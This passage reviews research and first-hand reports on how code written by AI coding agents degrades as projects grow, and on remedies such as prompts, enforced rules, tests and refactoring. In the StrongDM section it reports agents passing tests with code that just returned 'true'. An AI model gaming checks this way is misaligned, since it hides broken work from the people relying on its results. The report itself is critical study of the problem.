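Companies review code more consistently than many open-source projects do, so decay might look different in their codebases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened across all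 developers at the same time, so it is unclear whether AI caused it.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become more common as a share of pull requests. In the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out harm that appears more slowly. They did not measure complexity, and teams rarely revert code just because it is awkward to build on.

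There are two reasons for caution about the flat revert rate. First, human review fell from 89% of pull requests to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. With fewer people reading the code, some problems may go unnoticed for longer. Second, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, by the researchers' estimate, while feature pull requests grew 2.1 times. The researchers had no records of the bugs themselves, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI.

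Unlike the projects that adopted Cursor, the company kept its gain in speed. Three months after developers started using AI, their output was about 1.3 times what it would have been without it, and after nine months it was 1.4 times. If decay were quickly making changes harder, we would expect the gain to shrink. But the company's tools improved during those months, which could have hidden the effects of growing decay. The company also roughly doubled its number of repositories between 2024 and 2026, so a lot of the work was probably in new code.

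Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is not significantly different from zero. The difference could arise because a long history of changes makes code harder for agents to work on, or because agents are better at the languages of the newer code. The company's oldest code is in Ruby, and its newer services are in TypeScript, Python and Go.

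### People were still involved

All of these codebases mix code from agents and people, and people review at least some of the changes. The results therefore describe what happens when a team adds agents to its work, not when agents alone extend their own code.

Reviewers can supply knowledge that an agent lacks. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that in 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, the reviewer named an existing part of the repository outside the change. In one case, an agent had written documentation, and a reviewer pointed out that another function, already defined elsewhere, was the more common choice. Comments like this counter the failure Zechner describes, in which an agent misses what already exists. We would expect faster decay without them.

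Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Some of the projects studied may therefore have less human involvement than the word "team" suggests, but none of the studies reports separate results for unreviewed code.

Difference-in-differences also can't cover projects that used agents from the start, because it needs months without the tool for comparison. Larsen and Moghaddam, for example, required at least six months of history before adoption. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the beginning or after years of development, so the method misses one of the two main groups. Agents are most likely to have made the original design decisions in that group.

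## Reports from codebases written almost entirely by agents

Most of the evidence on projects that used agents from the start comes from a few teams that let agents write nearly all of a codebase and then published an account of it. In the larger projects, the agents made thousands of changes to their own code, far more than in any of the experiments. But none of the projects had a control group, so nobody knows how they would have gone with human programmers.

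Reports on six projects are detailed enough to be useful. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built a product that hundreds of the company's employees have used. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents wrote a compiler. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes how agents at Cursor wrote a web browser called FastRender. Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, studied the development of a tool that makes university documents accessible to people with disabilities. Horthy has spoken several times about a project that HumanLayer abandoned. The sixth project is Claude Code itself, which outsiders know mainly from its developers' remarks and a leak of its source code.

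| Project | Size | Time | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal product | About 1 million lines | 5 months | Codex agents; 3 engineers, later 7, set the tasks and rules |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | 16 Claude agents at once; one researcher wrote the tests and instructions |
| Cursor's browser | Over 1 million lines | About 1 week | About 2,000 agents at the peak, with no human steering during a run |
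| HumanLayer's project | 30,000 to 40,000 lines | 3 to 4 months | Agents under light supervision |
| University document tool | 420,000 lines, plus 1.16 million of tests, checks and documentation | 12 weeks | Claude agents; one engineer set the goals and read almost none of the code |
| Claude Code | About 500,000 lines | Over a year | Anthropic's engineers, using Claude Code |

### Who is giving the evidence

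OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor sell coding agents, so they benefit from success stories. HumanLayer benefits from its failure story because it sells tools that keep people in control of agents. The most credible statements are probably those that go against the author's interest, such as Lopopolo's remark that Codex copies weak patterns and Carlini's that Claude often broke existing features when adding new ones.

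Some failures have probably gone unreported, because a company that quietly deletes a bad codebase has little reason to write about it. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* says that only a few companies have written publicly about going fully "lights-off", meaning that nobody reads the code. The published cases are also unusual, since Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) estimates that AI generated only 1.9% of the enterprise code in production.

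These accounts involve models from mid-2025 to mid-2026 that newer ones have since replaced, so any limits the teams reached may have moved, possibly by a lot. When Carlini gave the compiler project to each model in the Claude 4 series, the early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the Linux kernel.

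### What went wrong as the code grew

Near the end of the compiler project, the agents started to break existing features frequently when they added new ones. Carlini set up continuous integration, which runs the tests on every new commit, and enforced it more strictly so that new commits couldn't break existing code. Carlini also tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, and reports that new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing features. It isn't clear whether this breakage came before or after the stricter checks. The pattern resembles the result from *SWE-Milestone*, in which strong models kept adding features while old tests broke.

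Decay is only one possible explanation. The remaining tasks were among the hardest, such as generating 16-bit code that fits within Linux's 32-kilobyte limit (Claude's came to over 60 kilobytes). A larger compiler also has more features to break, even if its design is good.

Carlini also noticed that the agents often reimplemented existing functions, a tendency that Ma and colleagues later measured. He therefore assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticise the design and improve the structure. He judged the final code to be reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer would write. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

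At OpenAI, Codex agents copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and Lopopolo writes that this inevitably leads to drift. This matches the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Zhu, Xu and colleagues. But Lopopolo defends sometimes having agents deliberately rewrite part of a public library, which looks like waste in those studies. The agents could then inspect, test and change the code. For example, they wrote their own helper for running tasks in parallel, with complete test coverage and a direct connection to the product's monitoring. A count of rebuilt library functions would include this helper along with the accidental ones.

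Cursor's agents first built a simple browser without JavaScript, and its architecture turned out to be unfit to grow into a full browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin blames the original instructions. If so, the agents were in much the same position as those in *SlopCodeBench*, whose prompt doesn't mention that more requirements will follow. They designed a program for the task they had, and it was a bad starting point for the next one.

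The browser also accumulated temporary fixes. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, reports that one agent needed a JavaScript engine before the other agents had finished theirs, so it added QuickJS, an existing one. Lin recalls that the agent planned to remove QuickJS once the other engine was ready. Human teams do this too, and it is technical debt in Cunningham's sense because the agent knowingly took a shortcut that it planned to undo. Another agent put JavaScript behind a switch and turned it off. When Lin demonstrated the browser in January 2026, it could load GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN a little slowly, without JavaScript.

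In an interview with the Agentic AI Foundation, Horthy described an overcomplicated system that HumanLayer's agents had built. Four separate processes communicated through sockets, standard input and output, and an unusual event system, all controlled by an "insanely complicated state machine". The company eventually archived the codebase. In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, host Joe Ruscio gave a secondhand account of startup founders who had Claude generate their cloud infrastructure code in about a day and planned to spend a day or two reviewing it. They spent three weeks instead, and ended up with about 20% as much code.

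### An outside look at Cursor's browser

Most of these accounts depend on the builders' own opinion of the code, but Cursor published its browser's code, so outsiders could measure it. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of the systems the group sees. The browser scored 2.1 out of 5 for architecture because its components depended too heavily on each other. Software Improvement Group estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a codebase with four stars, its target for new systems.

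The fourfold figure is a prediction from the code's structure, since nobody timed any changes to the browser. The studies discussed earlier reached different conclusions about how well structure predicts effort. Software Improvement Group also sells the tool that produced the scores. The company reports no measurements from earlier versions, so the score doesn't show whether the code got worse as it grew or was bad from the beginning.

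Cursor's view was more positive. Lin wrote that new agents could still understand the code and make meaningful progress, despite its size. Both views could be right, since an agent can make progress even if every change takes four times as long as it should. Lin doesn't report how the effort per change varied over time, which would show whether the work was getting harder.

### Cleaning up by rule

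The engineers at OpenAI used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Lopopolo says this didn't scale. They then wrote "golden principles" into the repository, such as using shared utility packages instead of handwritten helpers and not guessing at the shape of data. Codex agents now regularly search the code for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. People can review most of these pull requests in under a minute.

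The team also enforced a strict architecture from early on. Each part of the product has the same layers, from data types at the bottom to the user interface at the top, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Agents wrote the programs that check these rules, and the error messages include instructions for the next agent on how to fix the problem. This gave the team a record of the intended design that a program can check, which most projects lack. Lopopolo notes that companies usually put off this kind of structure until they have hundreds of engineers.

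Written instructions worked less well on their own. The team first tried one large AGENTS.md file, but it crowded the task out of the agents' context and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. One agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code.

Davis and colleagues describe the best-documented success, and their project went through a similar change. The engineer, a software engineering professor and co-author of the paper, used Claude for 12 weeks and deliberately read almost none of the code it wrote. Their account relies less on memory than the others because it includes 88 notes written during the project and a repository history of 18,662 commits.

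At first, the engineer had agents check that other agents were respecting the boundaries between components. As the codebase grew, it no longer fit in one agent's context, so the engineer divided the checks by area. The checks were expensive and gave inconsistent results, and the structure kept drifting. The engineer then wrote a catalogue that listed each component's files, its boundaries and the checks that applied to it. Ordinary programs gradually replaced the agents for checking.

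This is the clearest example in these accounts of the problem Zechner describes, in which agents miss more as the codebase grows. It shows a remedy too, since a program that checks every file misses nothing its rules cover. Before an agent started a task, the system also used the catalogue to find the rules that applied to the files the agent was going to change, and added only those rules to its instructions.

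The protection required 2.75 lines of tests, checks, documentation and tools for every line of the product, including 577 checks written specifically for the project. This supporting code can decay too, and somebody has to keep it up to date. The whole project still cost only about $60,000, of which $50,000 was the engineer's salary.

The evidence that the product succeeded is weaker than the evidence about how the engineer built it. The product processes the engineer's own slide decks in about a minute each, and another user converted a course's slides with few concerns. Other users found documents that passed the accessibility checkers but had lost some of their meaning. Changes to the repository also slowed in the last stage of the project. The paper attributes this to a shift toward making the product more reliable after the government extended the deadline for accessible documents. That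 is plausible, but changes would also slow if the codebase had become harder to modify.

Neither project is old enough to show how well the architecture of a fully agent-written system will hold together over years, and Lopopolo says nobody knows yet. The OpenAI team got more done per engineer as it grew from three people to seven, which is evidence against rapid decay. But Codex and the tools around it also improved during those five months, which may have hidden some of the decay.

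### Can agents recover on their own?

HumanLayer left questionable code in place to see whether its agents could recover from it. They didn't, and the code kept getting more complicated. Horthy has concluded that current models can't maintain code quality over time without a lot of human steering, and that better harnesses won't fix this.

In *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, Horthy (2026) blames the decay on how developers train the models. Training rewards patches that pass the tests, so a tangled solution gets the same reward as a clean one. Bad architecture only causes problems months later, when somebody tries to change the code, and those problems are hard to trace to the decision that caused them. Horthy concludes that no amount of checking around the model can make up for what its training left out.

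The training argument explains why agents might neglect maintainability by default, but it doesn't rule out compensating for this with a harness. OpenAI tried this with rules and the university project with checks, and both teams report that it worked. HumanLayer's experiment didn't test this approach, because the team chose to leave the bad code alone. Horthy also admits he has no proof that newer models are no better at maintaining code, and says good benchmarks for this don't exist.

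In a later run, Cursor's agents restructured the browser from one large program into many self-contained packages. This left the repository badly broken, but they had working code again within a few days. Lin takes this as a sign that the system can work through a broken state without getting stuck or making things worse. This is the best evidence in these accounts that decay doesn't always lead to more decay.

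Several things may explain why Cursor's agents succeeded where HumanLayer's failed. Cursor had newer models and far more agents, and could compare its browser with detailed public web standards, while HumanLayer's product had no such reference. Cursor had also rewritten its instructions before the later run. People at OpenAI, in the university project and on the compiler likewise decided what kind of problem the agents should fix. This fits the experiments, where agents usually left faulty code unchanged but almost always followed an explicit rule.

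Horthy still lets agents work alone in some parts of HumanLayer's codebase. In the Heavybit interview, Horthy said this works when good examples are close to where the agent will add code. Zhu, Xu and colleagues found the same thing in their experiments, where the location of examples mattered more than their number.

### Teams that think decay doesn't matter much

Cursor's engineers let agents commit code with small errors, which other agents usually fixed soon afterwards. When the engineers had earlier required every commit to be completely correct, a single typo could stop the whole system, because many agents tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Lin says the error rate stayed "small and constant" and suggests a final clean-up before each release.

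This is good evidence that ordinary mistakes didn't pile up, but weaker evidence about design. The errors Lin mentions, such as incorrect syntax and changed interfaces, are ones that the compiler for the Rust programming language catches immediately. An overgrown function or a needless dependency still compiles, so no agent has to fix it.

StrongDM, which sells access-control software, goes further. According to Willison, its team's rules forbid people to write or review code. The team also believes that each engineer should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI tokens. Zero Shot Press' *The Software Factory* attributes this confidence to a change that one of the team's founders noticed in late 2024, when long agent sessions began to "compound correctness rather than error". If that is right, each correct piece of work makes the next one more likely to be correct, which is the opposite of compounding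 decay.

The team tests how the code behaves and doesn't read it. It built working copies of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs, and runs thousands of test scenarios against them every hour, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*. The same commentary describes agents getting past the tests with code that just returned "true", and warns that subtler versions of this will be harder to catch. The team has existed only since July 2025. One of its members was still explaining how to copy its approach in May 2026, in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory*.

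Tests like StrongDM's can show that the software works now, but not how hard the next change will be. A team could reasonably reply that this difficulty matters less when agents do all the work, since they can cheaply try again or even rewrite the product from scratch. The compiler cost about 20 cents a line to write, so HumanLayer could have replaced its 40,000 lines for about $8,000 at that price.

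Software Improvement Group makes three objections to rewriting everything regularly. Rewriting can be expensive. Cursor's browser, for example, used an estimated 10 to 20 trillion tokens, worth several million dollars at list prices. Each new version also needs new security and reliability reviews, and it is hard to write dependable tests for a system whose parts can't be separated. The objection about testing seems the strongest. The price per line may well fall, but a team that doesn't fully know what its old program does can't check that the new one does the same.

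Unread code also becomes a problem when something fails and agents can't fix it. Horthy describes having to dig through code that nobody had read for three months while the site was down and users were angry. Being able to produce code easily helps in that situation only if the team can rewrite the product faster than someone can find the bug.

### Claude Code and its own source code

Claude Code is the best-known example of an agent that maintains its own source code. In December 2025, Boris Cherny, who leads its development, said that Claude Code had written all of Cherny's contributions to the project in the previous 30 days. According to Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, these included 259 pull requests and about 40,000 added lines. In March 2026, Cherny said that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code", but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic has never defined what such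 percentages measure. In May 2025, Cherny had estimated 80% to 90%, so people probably wrote some of the older code.

Outsiders saw the result on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that this exposed the tool's full architecture. Analysts disagree on the code's size, and *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) counted only 163,318 lines. But both that analysis and Tech Trenches describe a file called `print.ts` with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. Tech Trenches says these are all in a single 3,167-line function, which handles everything from rate limits to loading plugins.

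*SlopCodeBench* measures this kind of growth on a much smaller scale. The most complex function in an average *SlopCodeBench* program reached a cyclomatic complexity of 69 by the last checkpoint, about a seventh of the figure for `print.ts`. The similarity suggests that agents concentrate complexity in real products as well as in small test problems. But the leak shows only one moment in the tool's history, so it can't show whether the function grew one patch at a time, who wrote the first version, or whether the problem was getting worse.

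Other criticisms of the leaked code are less convincing. *Claude Code Source Leak* reports 64,464 lines with no automated tests, but companies often leave tests out of the software they ship. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic shipped a known bug in compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit the model's context, although the fix needed only three lines. Its evidence is a comment in the code about repeated failures that were wasting about 250,000 requests to the model every day. But programmers often write such comments to explain a fix they have just made, so the comment doesn't prove that the bug was still there.

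The bug shows how a fault in an agent's code can affect the people who maintain it. Cherny's team uses Claude Code to write Claude Code, so its own long sessions could have failed in the same way. But the decay would reinforce itself only if the fault made the agent worse at repairing itself, and the comment describes wasted requests rather than worse code. The developers use the tool all day, so they could also notice a serious fault quickly and go back to an earlier release while they fixed it.

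After the leak, Cherny said the team should prevent such mistakes by "finding ways to go faster, rather than introducing more process", with more automation and Claude checking the results. Tech Trenches presents this as the team's general attitude to code quality, but Cherny was talking about a manual step in the release process. The claim that the team sees no point in reviewing AI-generated code comes from an online commenter, so it is weak evidence of what the team does.

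The messy code didn't stop Claude Code from becoming a commercial success. Horthy put its annual revenue at $4 billion, possibly $9 billion, without giving a source. A product can sell well while becoming more expensive to change, especially if its owner can afford a lot of computing power. Anthropic has the records that could show whether this is happening, such as how often changes to `print.ts` break something and how many tokens an agent uses per change.

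## Tests of ways to slow the decay

A remedy for design decay can make the initial code cleaner, reduce the damage from each later change, or repair existing damage. Cleaner initial code alone only delays the problem, because the code keeps getting worse at the same rate. Researchers have tested many remedies, but few of the tests ran long enough to show a change in that rate.

### Asking for cleaner code

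The easiest remedy is to prompt the agent for cleaner code. Orlanski and colleagues reran three models on *SlopCodeBench* with two other prompts. The anti-slop prompt bans "god functions" (functions that do far too much) and tells the agent to minimise unusual defensive checks, variables used only once, trivial wrappers and long chains of `if` and `else`. The plan-first prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and then refactor it. It lists most of the same bad habits but doesn't mention god functions.

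| Model | Prompt | Structural erosion | Verbosity | Strict rate | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
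| GPT 5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt cut erosion by 34% for GPT 5.3 Codex, 45% for GPT 5.4 and 58% for GPT 5.5. Plan-first reduced erosion less for all three. This may be because only the anti-slop prompt mentions the fault that the erosion score measures. If so, part of the improvement comes from agents following instructions rather than designing better.

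The programs kept getting worse, though. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished its problems with cleaner code than it started with. If erosion increased at the agents' average rate, GPT 5.3 Codex's anti-slop programs would still need about eight more checkpoints to become as eroded as its ordinary ones.

The prompt's wording may help explain why the trend persisted. From the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt also includes an instruction to focus only on adding the new features. An agent that follows it will write tidy additions and leave the old functions unchanged.

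The cleaner code did not work better. The strict rate fell by an average of 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 points with plan-first, and the two prompts raised costs by an average of 12.1%. The fall in the strict rate is uncertain because each combination was run only once and most of the fall came from GPT 5.5. That model's rate dropped from 14.8% to 9.2%, a difference of 11 checkpoints, which a few early mistakes could cause.

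### Rules in a file

Teams use context files to give an agent the same instructions in every session. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 58 bug-fixing tasks that Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved only some of the time. It solved 50.0% without a file and 63.8% with either a set of hand-picked rules or files drawn at random from GitHub, so the content of the rules hardly seemed to matter.

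The gain may be mostly noise. In the team's next experiment, the agent solved an average of 60.3% of the same tasks over three runs without rules, which removes most of the 13.8-point difference.

Zhang and colleagues also removed 18 rules one at a time. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" hurt most, lowering the pass rate by 20 points. This was the only individually significant result, and it would not survive a strict correction for testing 18 rules. If the effect is real, the rule that helps most with the bug at hand may also worsen decay, because it forbids cleaning up along the way. A benchmark of separate bug fixes can't measure the later effect on the codebase.

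Other studies have found mixed results from context files. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a finding that context files do not consistently raise the share of tasks that agents resolve but increase token costs by more than 20%. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites one study in which the files saved time and tokens, and another in which agents followed the rules less as a session went on.

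*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 100 popular projects, 62% of the files repeated rules that a linter (a program that checks code against style rules) could already enforce. It also reports that 42% of the files, including some of the same ones, were longer than 200 lines. These figures come from automated heuristics, and they don't show whether either habit makes the code worse.

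This is consistent with Zhu, Xu and colleagues' finding that agents nearly always follow a rule about one specific design choice. Such a rule can stop a particular pattern from spreading, but there is much weaker evidence that a general list of good advice improves an agent's work.

### Rules that a program enforces

An agent can overlook a written rule, so Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, built a tool that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into checks that can reject the agent's changes. Some block forbidden commands before they run. Others search the code for banned patterns, or build a graph of module imports and look for forbidden links. For rules that need judgement, a language model reviews the change but can only issue a warning.

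Sharma ran GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects:

| What the agent received | Final changes with no violations | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| The rules as text | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| The rules, plus criticism from another model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| The rules, plus automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The checks removed every violation of the rules about commands and architecture, leaving only violations in the details of the code. But the agent with checks had an advantage, because it got up to five rounds to satisfy the same checks that Sharma used to score all three groups. The checks also flagged some code that broke no rules. People examined a sample of the violations flagged in the projects' existing code and found that 83% were real.

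The increase in resolved tasks is small but statistically significant (p = 0.03), so there is no sign that strict rules hinder bug fixing.

In principle, enforcement should stop the kinds of decay the rules cover from getting worse, because it blocks changes that add violations. Sharma's tasks were separate bug fixes, so they can't confirm this. The only long-run evidence comes from the OpenAI and university projects, which had no control group.

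Enforcement also works only for rules that someone has thought to write. A check rejecting any new `getattr` call that falls back to `None` would have caught the shortcut in the earlier example. It would also reject legitimate calls for optional settings, unless the team had recorded which settings are optional.

### Tests and outside checks

Pan and colleagues traced most of the harm in their benchmark to inherited test failures and advised teams to keep the old tests in the repository. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested a related remedy, telling the agent when its work has failed. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent starts each request in a new session, working on its own earlier code, and never sees the tests used to check its work.

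Without intervention, the ten models completed an average of 51% of the chains, where completing a chain means that the final code passes every hidden test. The average was 59% when the agent was told after each failed request only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair its work.

This remedy repairs damage and protects later work. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had never been wrong. After an unrepaired mistake, it failed about twice as often, and the odds of failure roughly doubled again with each further mistake. Some of this is because mistakes cluster in the harder parts of a project, but agents attempting the same requests from the developers' code still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. This is among the best evidence that damage can compound, although the damage here is wrong behaviour rather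 than poor design.

With the repair round, the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, because the agent was guessing at what had gone wrong. For the two models on which Cuadron and Gupta tested more specific feedback, one round that named the failing tests achieved about as much as three rounds of "verification failed".

Review by a second agent is a poor substitute for tests. When the ten models judged whether finished work was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

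In large projects, running every test after each edit can take too long. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave an agent a map showing which tests each source file might affect. With a small open model on 100 bug-fixing tasks, the share of previously passing tests that the agent broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. When they told the agent to write tests first but gave it no map, the share rose to 9.94%.

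These percentages make the effect look more general than it was. The agent broke 562 tests without the map and 155 with it. One task accounts for 310 of the 407 fewer broken tests, because the agent broke all 322 of its tests without the map and only 12 with it. Another 80 come from a task in which the agent with the map produced no change. Almost as many changes broke at least one test with the map (25) as without it (26). The map may prevent occasional large breakages, but 100 tasks are too few to tell.

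### Having agents clean up

Prompts and checks act on new code, so code that has already decayed has to be refactored. *SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. One agent added design faults to clean code from seven Python projects, and other agents were asked to remove them, with prompts that named the type of fault and the files involved. The best combination, Qwen Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 94% of the tests, but a language model scored its removal of the faults at only 50 out of 100, compared with 97 for the original clean code. The agents did worst when the fix had to be coordinated across several files, which is where architectural problems are found.

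The models date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. The prompts also described what was wrong and where, so the models had much less to work out themselves. *CodeTaste* (2026) points out that before an agent can reduce a codebase's technical debt, it has to notice which parts have become unmaintainable.

Automatic feedback can help agents refactor code. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an agent refactor 24,620 single-file programs, once using its own judgement and once with CodeScene's Code Health tool, which reports the type and location of each code smell. The tool raised the share of successful refactorings by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the programming language, and moved the agent from renaming things toward restructuring code. The agent also used three to five times as many tokens with the tool. A refactoring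 succeeded if the program still passed its tests and had a better Code Health score, so the researchers graded the agent partly on the same measure that guided it. One of the three researchers works at CodeScene.

On the worst files, those with a Code Health below 4.9 for C++ and 7.1 for Python, the agent succeeded less often with the tool than without it, because with the tool it tried more ambitious restructuring and broke more programs. The model was small and couldn't run the tests, so a stronger setup might not have this problem. If a stronger setup does have it, repair gets less reliable the longer a team waits.

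Repeated refactoring brings little further improvement. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked Codex and Claude Code to refactor 60 small Java programs ten times in a row, without saying what to change. Most of the improvement came in the first round. After that, complexity and code smells barely changed, while coupling (how many other classes each class depends on) kept rising. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. In the most extreme case, a model rewrote 31 times as much code as the original program contained before it first made no changes.

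The programs were already clean, so a messy project might still gain from a second round. But the result suggests that a standing instruction to "clean up" is risky without a specific target. OpenAI's routine had such a target, because its agents looked for violations of written principles.

### Leaving the mess for a better model

One argument that decay doesn't matter much is that rewriting takes little effort and a later model will clean up whatever today's model leaves behind. The best support for this is Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), in which an agent has to rewrite the live editing system of Proof, a document editor that crashed repeatedly after its launch. Several parts of the system could each change what counted as the current document. In the prompt, Every calls the code "vibecoded slop" and asks the agent how it would structure the code from the beginning.

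| Who did the rewrite | Total (of 100) | Simplification (of 25) | Proof of correctness and past fixes kept (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human senior engineers | 89 and 96 | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91 | 24 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.5 | 2 | 10 |

Scores rose from 33.5 to 91 across three successive Claude models, and 91 is within the range of the human engineers. A team that had waited for Fable 5 would have got a far better rewrite than one that used Opus 4.7. The comparison is loose because Every reports one run per model and the follow-up instructions differed. GPT-5.5 also worked from a plan that Opus 4.7 had written, and Fable 5 ran at a higher effort setting than the others.

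The last column shows that GPT-5.5 simplified the system well but did badly at proving that the new version still worked and still handled the failures that had caused past outages. According to Every, models often choose the right design but lose the fixes for such failures in the rewrite. In this benchmark, a model could recover the fixes because the workspace included notes from an outage. Many projects have no such notes, and the only record of a past failure may be an odd-looking line of code that a rewrite would delete.

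In the `getattr` example, after a year some features may depend on the missing setting being allowed, while others may fail quietly because of it. A better model can detect that the code accepts `None`, but the code doesn't show whether anybody wanted that. A rewrite therefore needs a specification, or tests that describe what users rely on and don't depend on the old code's internal structure. Tests that an agent wrote to match the old code would preserve its mistakes.

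If those exist, cheap rewriting does limit the harm, even if decay never slows down. Suppose a rewrite costs *C*, and each change since the last rewrite makes the next one cost *d* more. If the team rewrites after every *n* changes, decay and rewriting together cost about *C*/*n* + *dn*/2 per change. This is lowest when

*n* = √(2*C*/*d*)

If a rewrite costs $8,000 and each change adds $1 to the cost of every later change until the next rewrite (both figures are invented), the team should rewrite about every 126 changes. Decay would then cost about $126 per change, including the rewrites. If a rewrite cost $2,000, the team should rewrite about every 63 changes, and decay would cost about $63 per change. Cutting the price of a rewrite by three-quarters therefore only halves the cost of decay. That price also includes checking that the new version does everything the old one did, which may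 not get cheaper as quickly as writing code.

It is less clear that better models will clean up without being told to. Cuadron and Gupta measured how many newly broken tests each agent repaired while working on the next request. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten agents, repaired 30% without being told about them and 60% after a message reported them. The older Opus 4.8 repaired 22% and 36%. Newer models also don't always write cleaner code by default. In Orlanski and colleagues' tests, erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 between GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 to 0.76 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

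The case for waiting for better models to fix decayed code would be much weaker if rewrites that pass their tests regularly lost behaviour users depended on, or if decay hindered new models as much as old ones. To test the second possibility, researchers could save a project at several stages of decay, along with a clean version that behaves identically, and give every new model the same tasks on each. If the performance gap between the clean and decayed versions shrinks with each generation, today's decay will be easier to deal with later. If the gap stays the same while projects keep growing, decay will still be a problem when better models arrive.

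## What follows for AI research done by AI agents

Better models may eventually clean up decayed code, but agents now write much of the code for the research that produces those models. If decay slows the research, it also delays the models that might fix it. How much this matters depends on how much of the research agents do and whether their code lasts long enough to decay.

### How much AI research agents already do

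In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, by mid-August agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked there. Before June, the agents had run for less time than people worked.

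OpenAI published more figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. Inference code is shared software that a lab keeps for years, so the state of the code could partly explain the failure rate, but the tasks may simply be harder.

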